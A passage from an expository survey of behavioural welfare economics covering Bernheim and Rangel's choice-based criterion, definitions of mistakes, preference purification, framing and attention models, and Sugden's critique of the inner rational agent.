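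Under a *preponderance* criterion, economists would follow what a person usually chooses and ignore the exceptions. Some defences of the long-run criterion seem to rely on this idea, because she would rather wait for the 15 at every date before period 2 and changes her mind only then. But there is no agreed way to count. One can invent endless small variations on a setting, so comparing the number of situations on each side is meaningless. If we count by how often people face each kind of decision, choices made on the spot might outnumber those made in advance. A rare setting may also be the best one to rely on, for instance if somebody understands a set of options only when they are laid out in one unusual way.

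### Choices between choices

Bernheim and Taubinsky remark that an analyst who relies on a person's own answer about which of her choices should count has assumed the conclusion. Economists call her decision a *meta-choice*, a choice between two ways of choosing. Suppose she picks fruit the day before and chocolate when the snack arrives. To settle which choice takes effect, she must decide no later than the day before. She therefore makes the meta-choice in advance, and the dispute is about whether decisions made in advance are reliable.

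Bernheim and Rangel generalize the point. Someone who chooses between deciding now and deciding tomorrow is still choosing from the same fruit and chocolate, with an extra step, so her meta-choice is just another generalized choice situation. Adding it to the domain can only remove comparisons from P*. It can sharpen P* only if the economist also drops the choice situation she rejected, which means ranking the meta-choice above it. Nothing in her behaviour justifies that ranking. The economist could ask her to choose between the meta-choice and the rejected situation, but giving priority to her answer would need the same justification, and so on indefinitely. Her answers might also form a cycle, or those at each level might reverse those at the level below.

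Meta-choices can be biased as well. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine Norman, who ignores everything but the wrapper when some of the options come in shiny ones. If he is affected only when he sees a shiny wrapper, he will sensibly ask to choose among options in dull wrappers. If just thinking about shiny wrappers affects him, he will ask for the shiny ones, and his meta-choice will mislead the analyst. They also imagine Norma, who can take a history test or a biology test, each with 100 questions that pay $1 for a right answer. She would get 80 right in history and 85 in biology, so switching to biology is worth $5. But she believes that she would get 70 and 95, so she would pay up to $25 to switch. Giving her the choice doesn't change how well she knows either subject, but it introduces a new error about her own abilities.

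The same reasoning applies to the idea that welfare depends on what people would endorse on reflection. Their endorsement is another response that may depend on the time of day, who is asking and how the conflict is described. Bernheim considers a drinker who says, "I wish I could get myself to stop drinking so much!" He infers that, if she means it, she would commit herself to soda in advance. That gives the analyst another choice in favour of drinking less, but it does not resolve the conflict. Bernheim and Taubinsky also warn that people who are told their choices are inconsistent and given a chance to revise them may make them consistent merely because they think the researchers want them to.

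Reflection can still be useful, because it may remind someone of a fact she had overlooked. In that case her earlier choice rested on a misunderstanding, and the economist can set it aside for that reason. Philosophers may also have reasons to give considered judgements more authority than hasty ones. But because of the regress, that authority cannot be defended by appealing only to the person's own choices.

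### Defining a mistake without true preferences

Many economists define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, and then infer those preferences from the choices in which she made no mistake. This is circular, because identifying either one requires already knowing the other. Bernheim and Rangel avoid the circle by defining a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation that conflicts with her choices in situations that are not suspect. A situation is suspect if there is evidence that she misunderstood her options, and an economist can collect that evidence without knowing which option she prefers. On this definition, she is mistaken about what her options are, and her choice may be sensible given what she believes about them.

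Bernheim's 2016 paper develops the idea with another story about Norma. She must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier, but now misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas. She prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears, so she takes the yellow box. Her judgement about the boxes is *indirect*, because she cares about a box only for what it brings her. If she wants fruit for its own sake, her judgement about fruit is *direct*. If she wants fruit for the sensation of eating it, that judgement is also indirect, but she has eaten enough of each kind to be well informed.

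Bernheim holds that behavioural economists have found many faulty indirect judgements but no faulty direct ones. Someone who thinks Norma likes apples too much merely disagrees with her about what is worth having. He therefore defers to people's direct judgements about their own welfare, and to their indirect ones only when these rest on correct information. A critic could reply that nearly all the choices we observe are indirect, and that human reasoning is too faulty for any of them to deserve respect. Bernheim answers that the errors psychologists have found occur within limited areas of life, and his whole approach depends on this being true.

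He counts a choice as a mistake only if it meets two conditions. First, the person must have misread her options or their consequences, given the information she had. He calls this *characterization failure*. Second, the menu must include another option that she would choose instead in a setting where she does not misread them. Misreading alone is not enough. If Norma had liked pears better than apples, she would have been right to take the yellow box, although for the wrong reason. A reversal between settings without misreading is not enough either, because a person may weigh things differently in the two settings.

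What she says afterwards can help. If she opens the yellow box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may only have changed her mind. If she says she forgot about the pears and would otherwise have taken the red box, she has identified the error, even if the economist never finds out that she was expecting bananas.

The method also works where nobody knows the correct odds. Suppose Norma will pay up to $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passes her physics test. Nobody can tell whether $60 is too low, because her true chance of passing is unknown and the money may be worth more to her in one outcome than in the other. But if she recalls passing 70 per cent of her past science tests when the real figure is 90 per cent, and would pay $80 once reminded, an economist can set aside the $60 valuation. If the price is $70 and she declines to buy, her faulty memory has cost her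 $10.

Bernheim holds other economists to a high standard of proof when they set choices aside. In 2009 Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft reported that shoppers buy less when price tags include the sales tax than when the shop adds it at the till, and they based their welfare analysis on the choices made with the tax on the tag. Bernheim thinks they asserted that the shoppers were making a mistake without showing it. Shoppers leaving the store knew about the tax, and they may buy less when the tag mentions it because it makes them think about giving money to the government. He would want evidence that shoppers don't think about the tax at the shelf when the tag leaves it out. Such inattention seems much more likely than the other explanation, and some economists would surely act on it without waiting for proof.

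His definition has no obvious place for weakness of will, where someone knows exactly what is on offer and what will follow from it but fails to do what best serves her own aims. Bernheim and Taubinsky accept that this could happen. But calling it weakness of will when she abandons a planned salad for pizza assumes that her real aim is the one she had that morning. If psychologists could show that she decides by a procedure that could not serve any consistent aim, that would be evidence of failure, though Bernheim and Taubinsky are not sure how useful such evidence will be.

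### Whether latent preferences come back

Infante and colleagues see deleting suspect choices as similar to preference purification. Economists who remove the errors from a person's choices may seem to assume that they will be left with a latent preference, a consistent one that lies behind the inconsistent choices.

Bernheim denies that setting aside mistaken choices must leave a true preference. He believes that people construct their preferences only when they have to choose, so even a direct judgement by someone who understands everything may vary from one occasion to another. Someone whose choices are consistent may only be weighing things up in a similar way each time, rather than acting on an existing preference. He allows that "true preferences" can be useful in a model of behaviour, but regards them as fictions.

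His method has two steps. Economists first identify the choices that merit deference, and then apply P* to those choices, even if some of them conflict. Methods that recover preferences need the first step to produce a perfectly consistent set of choices, so economists who use them must call one side of every conflict a bias, with or without evidence. Bernheim and Taubinsky cite studies in which the weather at the time of a decision affects choices that have no immediate consequences. They know of no objective reason to think that people judge better in sunshine than in rain, or the reverse. An economist using the two-step method can keep the choices made in both kinds of weather and accept a range of welfare estimates. If the choices kept after the first step are consistent, a utility function can represent them, but it only summarises those choices.

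Bernheim also refuses to attribute to people preferences that they would never act on. Suppose that Norman never orders salad, and an economist proposes that he really prefers it but always gives in to habit. Bernheim would accept that Norman would be better off with salad, by Norman's own judgment, only if there were some setting in which he would order it. Bernheim and Taubinsky apply the same reasoning to a man who always picks whatever gives him the least utility, much like one imagined by Rubinstein and Salant. If he has other objectives, they argue, we must be able to conceive of a setting in which he would act on them. Their argument is harder to accept than the point about salad, because the man's unhappiness would be real even if he never chose to escape it.

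The answer meets the narrower charge, because economists can discard Norma's choice of the yellow box without assuming that she has a settled ranking of all fruit. They must still assume that she cares about what is in the box and not about its colour, and Bernheim concedes that every choice-based method needs some such assumption about what matters to people. They also need a reason to defer to the remaining choices, and they can no longer say that doing so satisfies true preferences. Thoma (2021) argues that approaches like this are plausible only if economists rethink the normative foundations of welfare measurement, and that this rethinking often remains implicit in their work. Bernheim's own reason for deferring to those choices is still that the chooser and the planner share an aim.

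### What surveys and brain data can add

Economists cannot detect a misunderstanding from choices alone, so they need other evidence to set a choice aside on that ground. They might track people's eyes to see whether they read to the bottom of a list, or test whether investors understand compound interest, as Bernheim and colleagues did in a study of financial education. Bernheim would also use evidence other than choices to predict choices that nobody has had the chance to make. No ordinary person makes a choice that measurably changes the risk of an oil spill, but people's reported well-being under different environmental conditions may help predict what they would pay to reduce that risk.

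He does not accept reported well-being as a measure of welfare in its own right. At a party, Norma says that wine would make her happier than soda, but she chooses soda because she has to drive home. Her choice took everything into account, including considerations that her narrow sense of "happier" left out. Numerical scales are a further problem because people may adjust them to their circumstances. For example, patients with a colostomy report being about as happy as everyone else, but they are often willing to pay large sums to have it reversed.

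Brain data may seem to avoid these problems, since nobody has to interpret a question. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, sets out what such data can establish. A common model of learning uses a *prediction error*, the difference between how well things turn out and how well the person expected them to:

δₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ).

Here *r*ₜ is the reward she receives, *V*(*s*) is the value she expects from being in situation *s*, and γ is her discount factor. (This δ is not the discount factor in the model of present bias.) If the outcome is better than she expected, δₜ is positive and she becomes more likely to repeat what she did. In conditioning experiments, the activity of certain dopamine neurons behaves much like δₜ, so measuring that activity gives a noisy measurement of δₜ.

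Such measurements can distinguish between two models that predict identical choices, if the models imply different prediction errors for those choices. They can also help identify when a drug cue begins to affect someone, which people find hard to report afterwards. But every term in the equation describes how a person learns and decides, and none represents how well off she is, so an economist cannot use measurements of δₜ to decide which of her choices to count. Zhu concludes that the welfare criterion has to come from argument.

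Zhu applies this to the United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which restricts tobacco sales according to the buyer's date of birth. On one account of why adolescents take up smoking, cues raise the appeal of cigarettes and weaken the influence of long-run interests, so many who start are making a mistake. On the rival account, rational addiction, they follow a stable plan that already allows for later dependence, and they make no mistake. Both accounts predict the same uptake, response to expected price changes and expressed wish to stop. But they imply different prediction errors, so brain data could in principle distinguish them. The existing evidence cannot, because it comes from animal studies and from experiments in which smokers look at smoking cues, not from decisions to buy cigarettes.

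The government assessed the Act by its effect on health, valuing each year of life in good health at £70,000. It used no brain measurements. Better brain scans might strengthen the claim that adolescents start smoking by mistake, but they could not show that health is the right standard for judging the policy.

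## The case for latent true preferences and the methods for recovering them

Even Bernheim, who regards true preferences as fictions, has to assume that Norma wanted fruit and not a box of a particular colour. Economists who believe in latent preferences build on assumptions like this one. A choice is a mistake only if it fails to get the person something she wanted, so an analyst who calls a choice a mistake already has some idea of what she wanted. These economists propose to work out the rest of her preferences and judge her welfare by them.

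### Mistakes and what people want

Suppose a household picks an electricity tariff that costs $900 a year when a rival supplier would provide the same electricity for $800. If it does this whenever both tariffs are available, perhaps because the cheaper one has a complicated price list, P* ranks the more expensive tariff above the cheaper one. Even Infante and colleagues, as we saw, would call this choice a mistake. We can agree without evidence of how carefully the household read the price list, because we know it wants to pay less for the same thing.

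Bernheim could answer that the household would surely choose the cheaper tariff if it saw the two yearly totals side by side, so the analyst could appeal to that choice without mentioning a latent preference. But this does not explain why we trust the choice made with the totals in view. The natural explanation is that the totals help the household get what it wanted all along.

Interference is also easier to defend when it corrects a mistake. Infante and colleagues contrast such correction with a parent limiting how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The child does want the chocolate and would enjoy it, so the parent overrules the child's wishes. An adviser who steers the household towards the cheaper tariff is helping it do what it was already trying to do.

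### The cafeteria

In a 2003 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler imagine the director of a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent on the counter. Something has to go at the front. The director could arrange the food as she thinks best for her customers, or try to give them what they would choose on their own. They argue that the second plan is incoherent, because what the customers would choose depends on the arrangement. They conclude that she should do what she thinks best, and call this approach libertarian paternalism because the customers remain free to take anything on the counter.

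The director now needs a standard for what is best. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein say that the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". What customers actually pick changes with the display, so that cannot be the judgement they mean. Infante and colleagues take them to mean what customers would pick with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. On this reading, if a customer takes cake when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is at the front, the director should work out which the customer would take under those conditions and put that at the front.

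This works only if the customer's answer would no longer depend on the display. Infante and colleagues object that Sunstein and Thaler assume this without defending it. The assumption is also in tension with Sunstein and Thaler's description of customers as lacking well-formed preferences, though a customer with no ready-made preference between cake and fruit might form one if she thought about it without error. The assumption is more plausible in another of their examples, the choice among many prescription drug plans. A patient choosing a plan largely wants to pay less for the drugs she takes, so her choice is more like choosing between electricity tariffs than between cake and fruit.

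### Preferences as judgements

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose 2012 book gave preference purification its name, explains how preferences can be mistaken. On his account, Jill prefers *x* to *y* if she ranks *x* above *y* after thinking about everything she takes to bear on their value. Hausman calls this ranking a *total comparative evaluation*. It is subjective, since the values are hers, but it is closer to a judgement than to a feeling, and she can have better or worse reasons for it.

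In Infante and colleagues' presentation, the account also explains why economists expect preferences to be consistent. If *x* is more valuable than *y*, all things considered, and *y* is more valuable than *z*, then *x* must be more valuable than *z*. The position of a cake on a counter should also not affect an evaluation based on relevant reasons, because position is no reason to value the cake. The requirement that Jill be able to rank every pair of options has a weaker basis, because it is not logically necessary, but without it her preferences could not settle every choice.

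Hausman thinks that people's preferences are usually good evidence about their welfare, but he does not think that well-being consists in getting what one prefers. People sometimes knowingly act against their own interests, and sometimes rank their options on the basis of false beliefs. But they usually give a lot of weight to how each option would affect them, and their beliefs about this are usually reasonable. Their preferences are less reliable evidence in settings that distort their judgement, so a cost-benefit analyst should ask whether people stated their valuations in such a setting. Hausman recommends purification as a way of measuring welfare, but has serious reservations about nudging people on that basis.

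On Hausman's account, a person who values a mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller has made a mistake. If her role is no reason to value the mug differently, at least one of the figures does not reflect her total evaluation. But the account does not identify which figure is wrong, or establish whether she has ever made a total evaluation of mugs.

An economist needs a model of how the error arises to find the right figure. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes a growing body of research that models people's welfare together with the forces that lead them to unwise decisions.

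### Using the frame as evidence

Salant and Rubinstein (2008) independently developed a framework much like Bernheim and Rangel's at about the same time. In their paper, *(A, f)*, *A* is the menu and *f* is the frame, their word for the ancillary condition. The frame might be the order of a list, the option marked as the default, or the number of options a person has time to consider. They show how much an analyst can lose by ignoring which frame produced which choice.

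In one of their models, a buyer gives each product a weight, multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that product, and picks the product with the highest total. If he gives brand A a weight of 3 and brand B a weight of 2, he buys A when each has one advertisement. When B has two advertisements and A has one, B's total is 4 and A's is 3, so he buys B. He will buy either brand if it is advertised enough, so P* does not rank them. But an analyst who counts the advertisements can see that he switches when B has more than 1.5 times as many as A, and can infer that he gives A 1.5 times the weight of B. If the weights reflect what he wants, A is better for him.

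In another model, a person has two orderings of the options, the order in which she notices them and her order of preference. She has time to consider only the first *n* options she notices, and picks the one she prefers among them. From a menu of *a* and *b*, she chooses the one she notices first when *n* is 1 and the one she prefers when *n* is 2. P* therefore ranks *a* above *b* only if *a* comes first in both orderings. It would stay the same if we swapped the two orderings, although only one of them describes what she wants. An analyst who knows *n* for each of these choices can tell which ordering it reveals.

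Bernheim and Rangel could reach the same conclusion about the hurried shopper by excluding the choices she made without seeing both options. Choosing which of the buyer's choices to exclude would be harder, because no level of exposure to advertisements is obviously free of influence. An analyst who uses the model can learn from all of the buyer's choices, but must assume that advertising multiplies a fixed weight and that this weight measures what the buyer wants.

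### Correcting beliefs and risky choices

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin use people's bets to identify false beliefs. They assume that a person prefers more money to less and a better chance of winning to a worse one. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times in a row. A man is indifferent between winning $10 if the next flip is tails and winning $10 if he draws a marked ball from a bag in which 60 of the 100 balls are marked. He must think that tails has a 60 per cent chance, when the true chance is 50 per cent. Kőszegi and Rabin call this error a *revealed mistake in beliefs*.

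The analyst then works out what he would have chosen if his beliefs had been correct. Suppose he turns down $5.50 in order to bet on tails, but would take $5.50 over a draw for the same prize in which only 50 of the 100 balls were marked. The bet on tails also has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so the analyst infers that he is better off with the $5.50. But this inference is based only on his bets, and he may have turned down the money because he enjoys betting on tails.

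Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) correct for the way people respond to stated probabilities. As Infante and colleagues describe the problem, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky medical choices. If the patient were awake, the doctor could ask her to reconsider. Since she is not, Bleichrodt and his co-authors propose a numerical correction.

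One method for recovering true preferences takes *expected utility* as the standard for rational choice. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The method describes actual choices with *prospect theory*, in which people replace each probability with a decision weight and count losses more heavily than gains. Analysts fit prospect theory to a patient's answers about gambles, then use the resulting utilities and the true probabilities to calculate expected utility.

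Suppose a woman is indifferent between $40 for sure and a 50 per cent chance of $100. Let the utility of nothing be 0 and the utility of $100 be 1. If she treats the 50 per cent as 0.5, the utility of $40 must be 0.5. But if the estimates show that she gives the 50 per cent a weight of only 0.42, then

*u*($40) = 0.42 × 1 = 0.42.

The corrected value of the gamble is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which exceeds 0.42, so the purified ranking places the gamble above the $40. If her utility is, say, a power function of money, the gamble is worth about $48 to her. She would always choose a sure $45 over the gamble, even though, according to the purified ranking, the $45 would leave her worse off than the gamble.

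The same arithmetic could change a medical decision. Suppose the patient said she was indifferent between living with her illness and having an operation with a 50 per cent chance of a full cure and a 50 per cent chance of death. The doctor can offer an operation with a 45 per cent chance of a cure. On a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health, her uncorrected answer gives life with the illness a utility of 0.5, so the doctor should not operate, but the corrected figure is 0.42, which means the doctor should. Yet if the patient woke up, she would presumably refuse, because she had said that a 50 per cent chance was only just good enough.

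The correction for losses gives the mug a single price. On a simple version of prospect theory, a seller asks more because she counts giving up the mug as a loss. The ratio of $7.12 to $3.12 implies that she weighs that loss about 2.3 times as heavily as gaining a mug. If we set that factor to 1, the mug is worth $3.12 to her whether she is buying or selling, and she is better off with $5 than with the mug.

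This result depends on treating the extra weight on losses as an error. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler thought this weight was a real part of what people want. Someone who gives a 50 per cent chance a weight of 0.42 may likewise understand the odds and care about security. Infante and colleagues object that such corrections show only that people choose as if they had made an error. Bleichrodt and his co-authors can reply that the doctor has to act, and that inconsistent answers can't guide that decision until someone interprets them. That is a good reason to have a method for interpreting them, but a weak reason to overrule a patient whose answers all pointed the same way.

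### Options that people overlook

P* counts a person as rejecting an available option whenever she chooses something else, even if she did not notice the option. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) construct a case where, for this reason, P* ranks two options in the opposite order to her true preference.

A supermarket sells up to four products: rice, muesli, oats and cornflakes. A customer likes them in that order, best first, but she only walks down the first aisle. Each aisle holds two products, and the muesli and cornflakes come in boxes too large to share an aisle. The shop always puts oats and cornflakes in the first aisle when it has them, and puts rice there only if there is room after it has placed everything else.

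| On sale | In the first aisle | She buys |
|---|---|---|
| Muesli, cornflakes | Cornflakes | Cornflakes |
| All four | Oats, cornflakes | Oats |
| Rice, muesli, oats | Muesli, oats | Muesli |
| Rice, muesli | Rice, muesli | Rice |

The muesli is never in the first aisle when the shop has cornflakes, so she never buys muesli when cornflakes are available. P* therefore ranks cornflakes above muesli, although she prefers muesli.

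Masatlioglu and his co-authors recover the right order from her purchases alone. They assume that removing a product she has not noticed does not change which other products she notices. This is true, for example, of someone who reads only the first page of search results, because deleting a result from the second page does not change the first. Under this assumption, removing a product can change what she buys only if she had noticed it.

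A shopper buys oats when all four products are on sale, and muesli when the cornflakes sell out. Her choice changed when the cornflakes were gone, so she must have noticed them and preferred the oats. When the oats sell out too, she switches from muesli to rice, so she had noticed the oats when she chose muesli, and preferred the muesli. She therefore prefers muesli to oats and oats to cornflakes, and so muesli to cornflakes.

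As Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge, Bernheim and Rangel would also take account of her inattention if they knew about it. The two approaches differ when nobody has watched her shop, because under Bernheim and Rangel's method her choices then stay in the welfare-relevant domain and P* misstates her preference. An economist who uses the attention model can find the error without further evidence, provided that the assumption about attention is right. That assumption may be wrong, since removing products she has overlooked from a crowded shelf might well help her notice others.

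The attention model can also leave unranked a pair that P* ranks. In the earlier example, a person chooses *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a* from the pairs, and *a* from all three. P* ranks *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*. The attention model also ranks *a* above *b*, because removing *b* from the full menu changes her choice, but it does not rank *b* and *c*. She may like *c* least and have overlooked *a* when the menu was *a* and *c*, or she may like *c* best and overlook it whenever *b* is on the menu. Masatlioglu and colleagues accept a comparison only if every preference that fits the choices supports it.

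Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, make a general case for basing welfare judgements on models of how people choose, and discuss some problems with doing so. One problem for the attention model is that it is hard to refute. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, note that it can explain any pattern of choices among three options, and 324 of the 864 possible patterns among four. An experiment with so few options could therefore hardly show that the model was wrong.

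### A stricter model of framing

*Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) presents a model of labels and recommendations that is easier to test. In the model, a product *x* has utility *u*(*x*) by itself and *u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*) when it carries a label such as "best-seller". The boost *v*(*x*) is never negative and does not depend on which other products carry the label. A buyer picks the product with the highest total utility.

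Suppose she buys a kettle when only the toaster has the label. Removing the label makes only the toaster less attractive, so she should still buy the kettle. If she buys a blender instead, she does not fit the model. Cheung and Masatlioglu prove that a buyer fits the model if and only if removing labels from products she did not choose never changes her choice.

Shops usually know only how many people bought each product. Cheung and Masatlioglu give an example in which 70 per cent of buyers choose product *a* when nothing has a label, 45 per cent when only *b* or only *c* has one, and 10 per cent when both do. No population of buyers who fit the model could produce these figures, although they look reasonable because *a* loses buyers as its rivals gain labels. Labelling *b* or *c* alone draws away 25 per cent of all buyers, so labelling both can draw away at most 50 per cent, which would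 leave *a* with at least 20 per cent.

Passing the test would show that labels act like a fixed boost to a product's value, but not whether the boost is a bias. Buyers would make the same purchases whether they correctly took "best-seller" as evidence of quality or were merely attracted by the label. A planner should count *v* as well as *u* in the first case, but only *u* in the second.

### When two models fit the same choices

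Bernheim's reply to the model-builders centres on this. He agrees that an economist who knew exactly how someone made her choices could infer what she wanted. But he doubts that we know enough about most choices to do this, and he thinks that models that fit the same choices can support opposite conclusions about welfare.

In his example, a person gives every option two scores, *s* and *u*. She rules out any option whose *u* is below a threshold, then picks the remaining option with the highest *s*. Norman, Norma and their daughter Felicity all agree that people choose this way. Suppose the threshold for *u* is 5.

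| Dish | *s* | *u* |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 7 | 6 |
| Fish | 4 | 9 |
| Pie | 9 | 2 |

The diner orders chicken. Norman thinks the score *u* measures how much she would benefit from a dish and the score *s* measures how much it stands out. On his view, she settled for the most eye-catching dish that was good enough, and fish would have been better. Norma thinks *s* measures the benefit and *u* measures how much a dish stands out, so she thinks the diner overlooked the pie, which would have been best. Felicity thinks both scores measure things the diner cares about, and that these conflict. The three could ask diners how satisfied they were, but Bernheim expects satisfaction to rise with both scores, because attractive options tend to stand out.

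The formula for present bias leads to the same trouble. When someone takes 10 in period 2 over 15 in period 3, defenders of the long-run criterion blame an irrational attraction to immediate rewards. Bernheim points out that she might instead truly discount by half for each period of delay, and overrate later rewards because of irrational anxiety about the distant future. Seen from period 1, the 10 is then worth 5 to her and the 15 is worth 3.75, so she should take the 10. Or perhaps a patient planner and an impulsive doer bargain inside her over each decision, and β measures the planner's bargaining power.

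More data on her choices would not show which of the three accounts is right, because all three predict the same choices. Some economists propose drawing welfare conclusions from any model that is falsifiable but has not yet been falsified. Bernheim objects that supporters of a rival account can say the same of theirs.

Even models that make different predictions tend to be hard to rule out. In a well-known study, New York taxi drivers appeared to aim for a daily income and to stop early on good days, which seemed to support the theory that people judge outcomes against a reference point. Bernheim notes that if the reference point applied to leisure instead, the theory would typically predict that drivers work more when the pay is better. Because the theory can fit either pattern, it is a poor basis for deciding which of a driver's choices were mistakes.

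Carpentiere and Petralia provide a partial answer. They consider a person who discards any option that another beats by one criterion, then picks the best of the rest by a second. They prove that her choices could equally come from someone who overlooks options that take too much effort to consider. The same final ranking fits both accounts. If removing an option changes her choice, both imply that she ranks the new choice above the old one, and the old one above the option removed. A planner could use that ranking without knowing which account was true.

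The two accounts agree partly because both treat the final criterion as the chooser's preference. A shopper might rule out meat whenever there is something else to eat, and then pick the tastiest of what remains. If she skips the meat counter to save effort, a planner might help her by pointing out a good steak. If she is a vegetarian, the first criterion is part of what she wants, and pointing out the steak would not help her.

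Some wants may never show up in choices. Bernheim describes a man who splits a prize equally with a partner because he would feel guilty about keeping it, but who might be happier if someone else imposed the unequal split. Letting him delegate the decision would not reveal this, because he would feel just as guilty about delegating it. Bernheim uses the example to show how little choices can tell us about well-being, but it also raises a problem for his own method. If the man always splits the prize equally, P* ranks the equal split above the unequal one, even for a planner who could impose the unequal split and spare him the guilt.

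### What a planner would need to know

One can believe in latent preferences and still doubt that planners can act on them. In *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2023, revised January 2026), Manski and Sheshinski assume that people have stable preferences and sometimes fail to act on them. They ask what a planner would have to know to improve on people's own choices.

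Suppose that treatment A would cure 60 per cent of patients and treatment B 50 per cent, and that the planner knows this. If the planner makes everyone take A, 60 per cent recover. If patients choose for themselves, the result depends on how many would respond to both treatments and how well each patient chooses. At best, every patient would respond to at least one treatment and picks one that works, so all of them recover. At worst, every patient who would respond to only one treatment picks the other, so only those who would respond to both recover, which could be as few as 10 per cent. The planner therefore cannot decide from the success rates alone whether to impose A or leave the choice to patients.

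To narrow the range, the planner needs to know how preferences vary across the population and how often people with each preference choose badly. Manski and Sheshinski think that planners rarely know this, because many combinations of preferences and errors could produce the same choices. In one of their numerical examples, the best menu does not always grow as people become more rational, so a planner cannot safely assume that people who choose better should have more options. Manski and Sheshinski recommend that economists treat the planner as boundedly rational too, and look for policies that are reasonable given how little the planner knows.

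## Sugden's case against the inner rational agent, and his alternative

Manski and Sheshinski doubt that planners can learn enough about people's stable preferences to act on them, while Infante and colleagues doubt that such preferences need exist. They object that purifiers treat each person as if she had an *inner rational agent*, a consistent reasoner enclosed in a psychological shell. The shell may give the agent poor information, distort its calculations or prevent it from carrying out its decisions. Purifiers try to work out what the agent would have chosen if the shell had worked properly.

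Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, explains that the inner rational agent is a metaphor for purifiers' assumption that everyone has a capacity to reach consistent judgements by error-free reasoning, and that this capacity stays the same from one setting to the next.

### The argument in six steps

1. Purifiers measure a person's welfare by the preferences she would reveal if she reasoned without error.
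2. These latent preferences can guide a planner only if they are complete and context-independent. They must rank every pair of options the planner has to compare, and rank them the same way under every ancillary condition.
3. Latent preferences are subjective. They are the person's own judgements about her life, and need not match any outside measure such as her wealth or health.
4. Their consistency therefore cannot come from the consistency of some objective quantity. The person must have a way of reasoning that would produce complete and context-independent preferences.
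5. Neither psychologists nor theorists of rational choice have described such a way of reasoning, and sound reasoning may leave some pairs of options unranked.
6. Where it does, a person can choose differently in different settings without making an error. Context-dependent choice is then no evidence of a mistake, and the planner may have no latent preference to recover.

A purifier could avoid this problem by giving up the claim that latent preferences are subjective and judging how well off people are by their health or wealth. But then it would be simpler to measure health or wealth directly, and the planner could no longer promise to make people better off by their own judgement. Infante and colleagues don't expect happiness reports to provide an objective standard for choices about mugs and snacks, because people rating their life satisfaction give extra weight to whatever they happen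 to be thinking about.

The claim most open to dispute is that sound reasoning can leave options unranked. Hausman, who gives purifiers their fullest account of preference, accepts this claim. Infante and colleagues return to the cafeteria example to show what follows from it.

### SuperReasoner

Joe takes either the cake or the fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter, and would even pay a little extra for it. Infante and colleagues imagine *SuperReasoner*, who has unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control but is otherwise exactly like Joe, including his feelings. A director who wants to satisfy Joe's latent preference needs to know what SuperReasoner would choose, and whether the position of the cake would still affect his choice.

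SuperReasoner knows everything the fruit would do for his health and exactly how much he would enjoy the cake. If some formula combined these facts into a verdict, he could apply it, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula exists. If the facts leave the question open, he has not concluded that the fruit is better, so his self-control doesn't help him resist the cake. He knows that being at the front doesn't make the cake more valuable, but he shares Joe's feelings and is drawn to whatever is there. He would break no principle of reasoning by following that inclination. He may therefore choose just as Joe does, in which case the director learns nothing from him about where to put the cake.

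SuperReasoner has not managed to compare the two options, whereas someone who is indifferent has compared them and found them equally good. Collins (2018), in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, a review of Sugden's book, nevertheless describes Joe and SuperReasoner as indifferent.

If rationality required a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap, arbitrarily if necessary, and stick to the result. But an equally rational SuperReasoner might have filled it the other way, and it is hard to see how a preference made up on the spot was already latent in Joe. Nor does a person need a complete ranking to avoid exploitation. Economists often defend consistency by pointing out that someone with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that returned her to where she started. Someone who refuses every exchange, whatever she owns, can't lose money in this way,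 even though no ranking would explain her behaviour.

The example assumes that the facts do not settle the choice between fruit and cake, so it cannot show how often this happens. It does show that an economist cannot infer error from inconsistency alone. An economist with separate evidence that Joe had misread a label would still have a good reason to discount his choice.

### Why two systems of thought do not supply the agent

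Many psychologists divide thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2, and Thaler and Sunstein use this division in *Nudge* to organise the evidence on human error. Infante and colleagues object to identifying the inner rational agent with System 2, because nobody has shown that reflective thinking produces complete and consistent preferences. System 1 evolved first, so it could presumably guide behaviour reasonably well without help. System 2 may have evolved later to assist with particular difficulties, in which case there is no reason to expect it to settle every choice by itself. This evolutionary account is speculative, but it is at least as plausible as the assumption that reflection works like a textbook theory of choice.

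They do think a two-system model may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, but they are more sceptical when economists extend it to ordinary inconsistencies. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, for instance, explain students' caution about small gambles in the laboratory by supposing that the typical student has deliberately limited her access to cash to control her spending.

This objection draws on an argument that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made in 1996 against the economist Charles Plott. Plott believed that people discover their consistent preferences through practice, so economists need psychology only to explain departures from rational choice. Sugden (2024) recounts in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that explained illusions and took accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances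 in fog because they use blur as a cue for distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly in other conditions, so explaining the error also partly explains the accurate judgements. Rational choices need a psychological explanation too, and purifiers do not offer one. When Sugden sent him the paper on the inner rational agent in 2015, Kahneman said he did not accept that his argument counted against Sunstein and Thaler.

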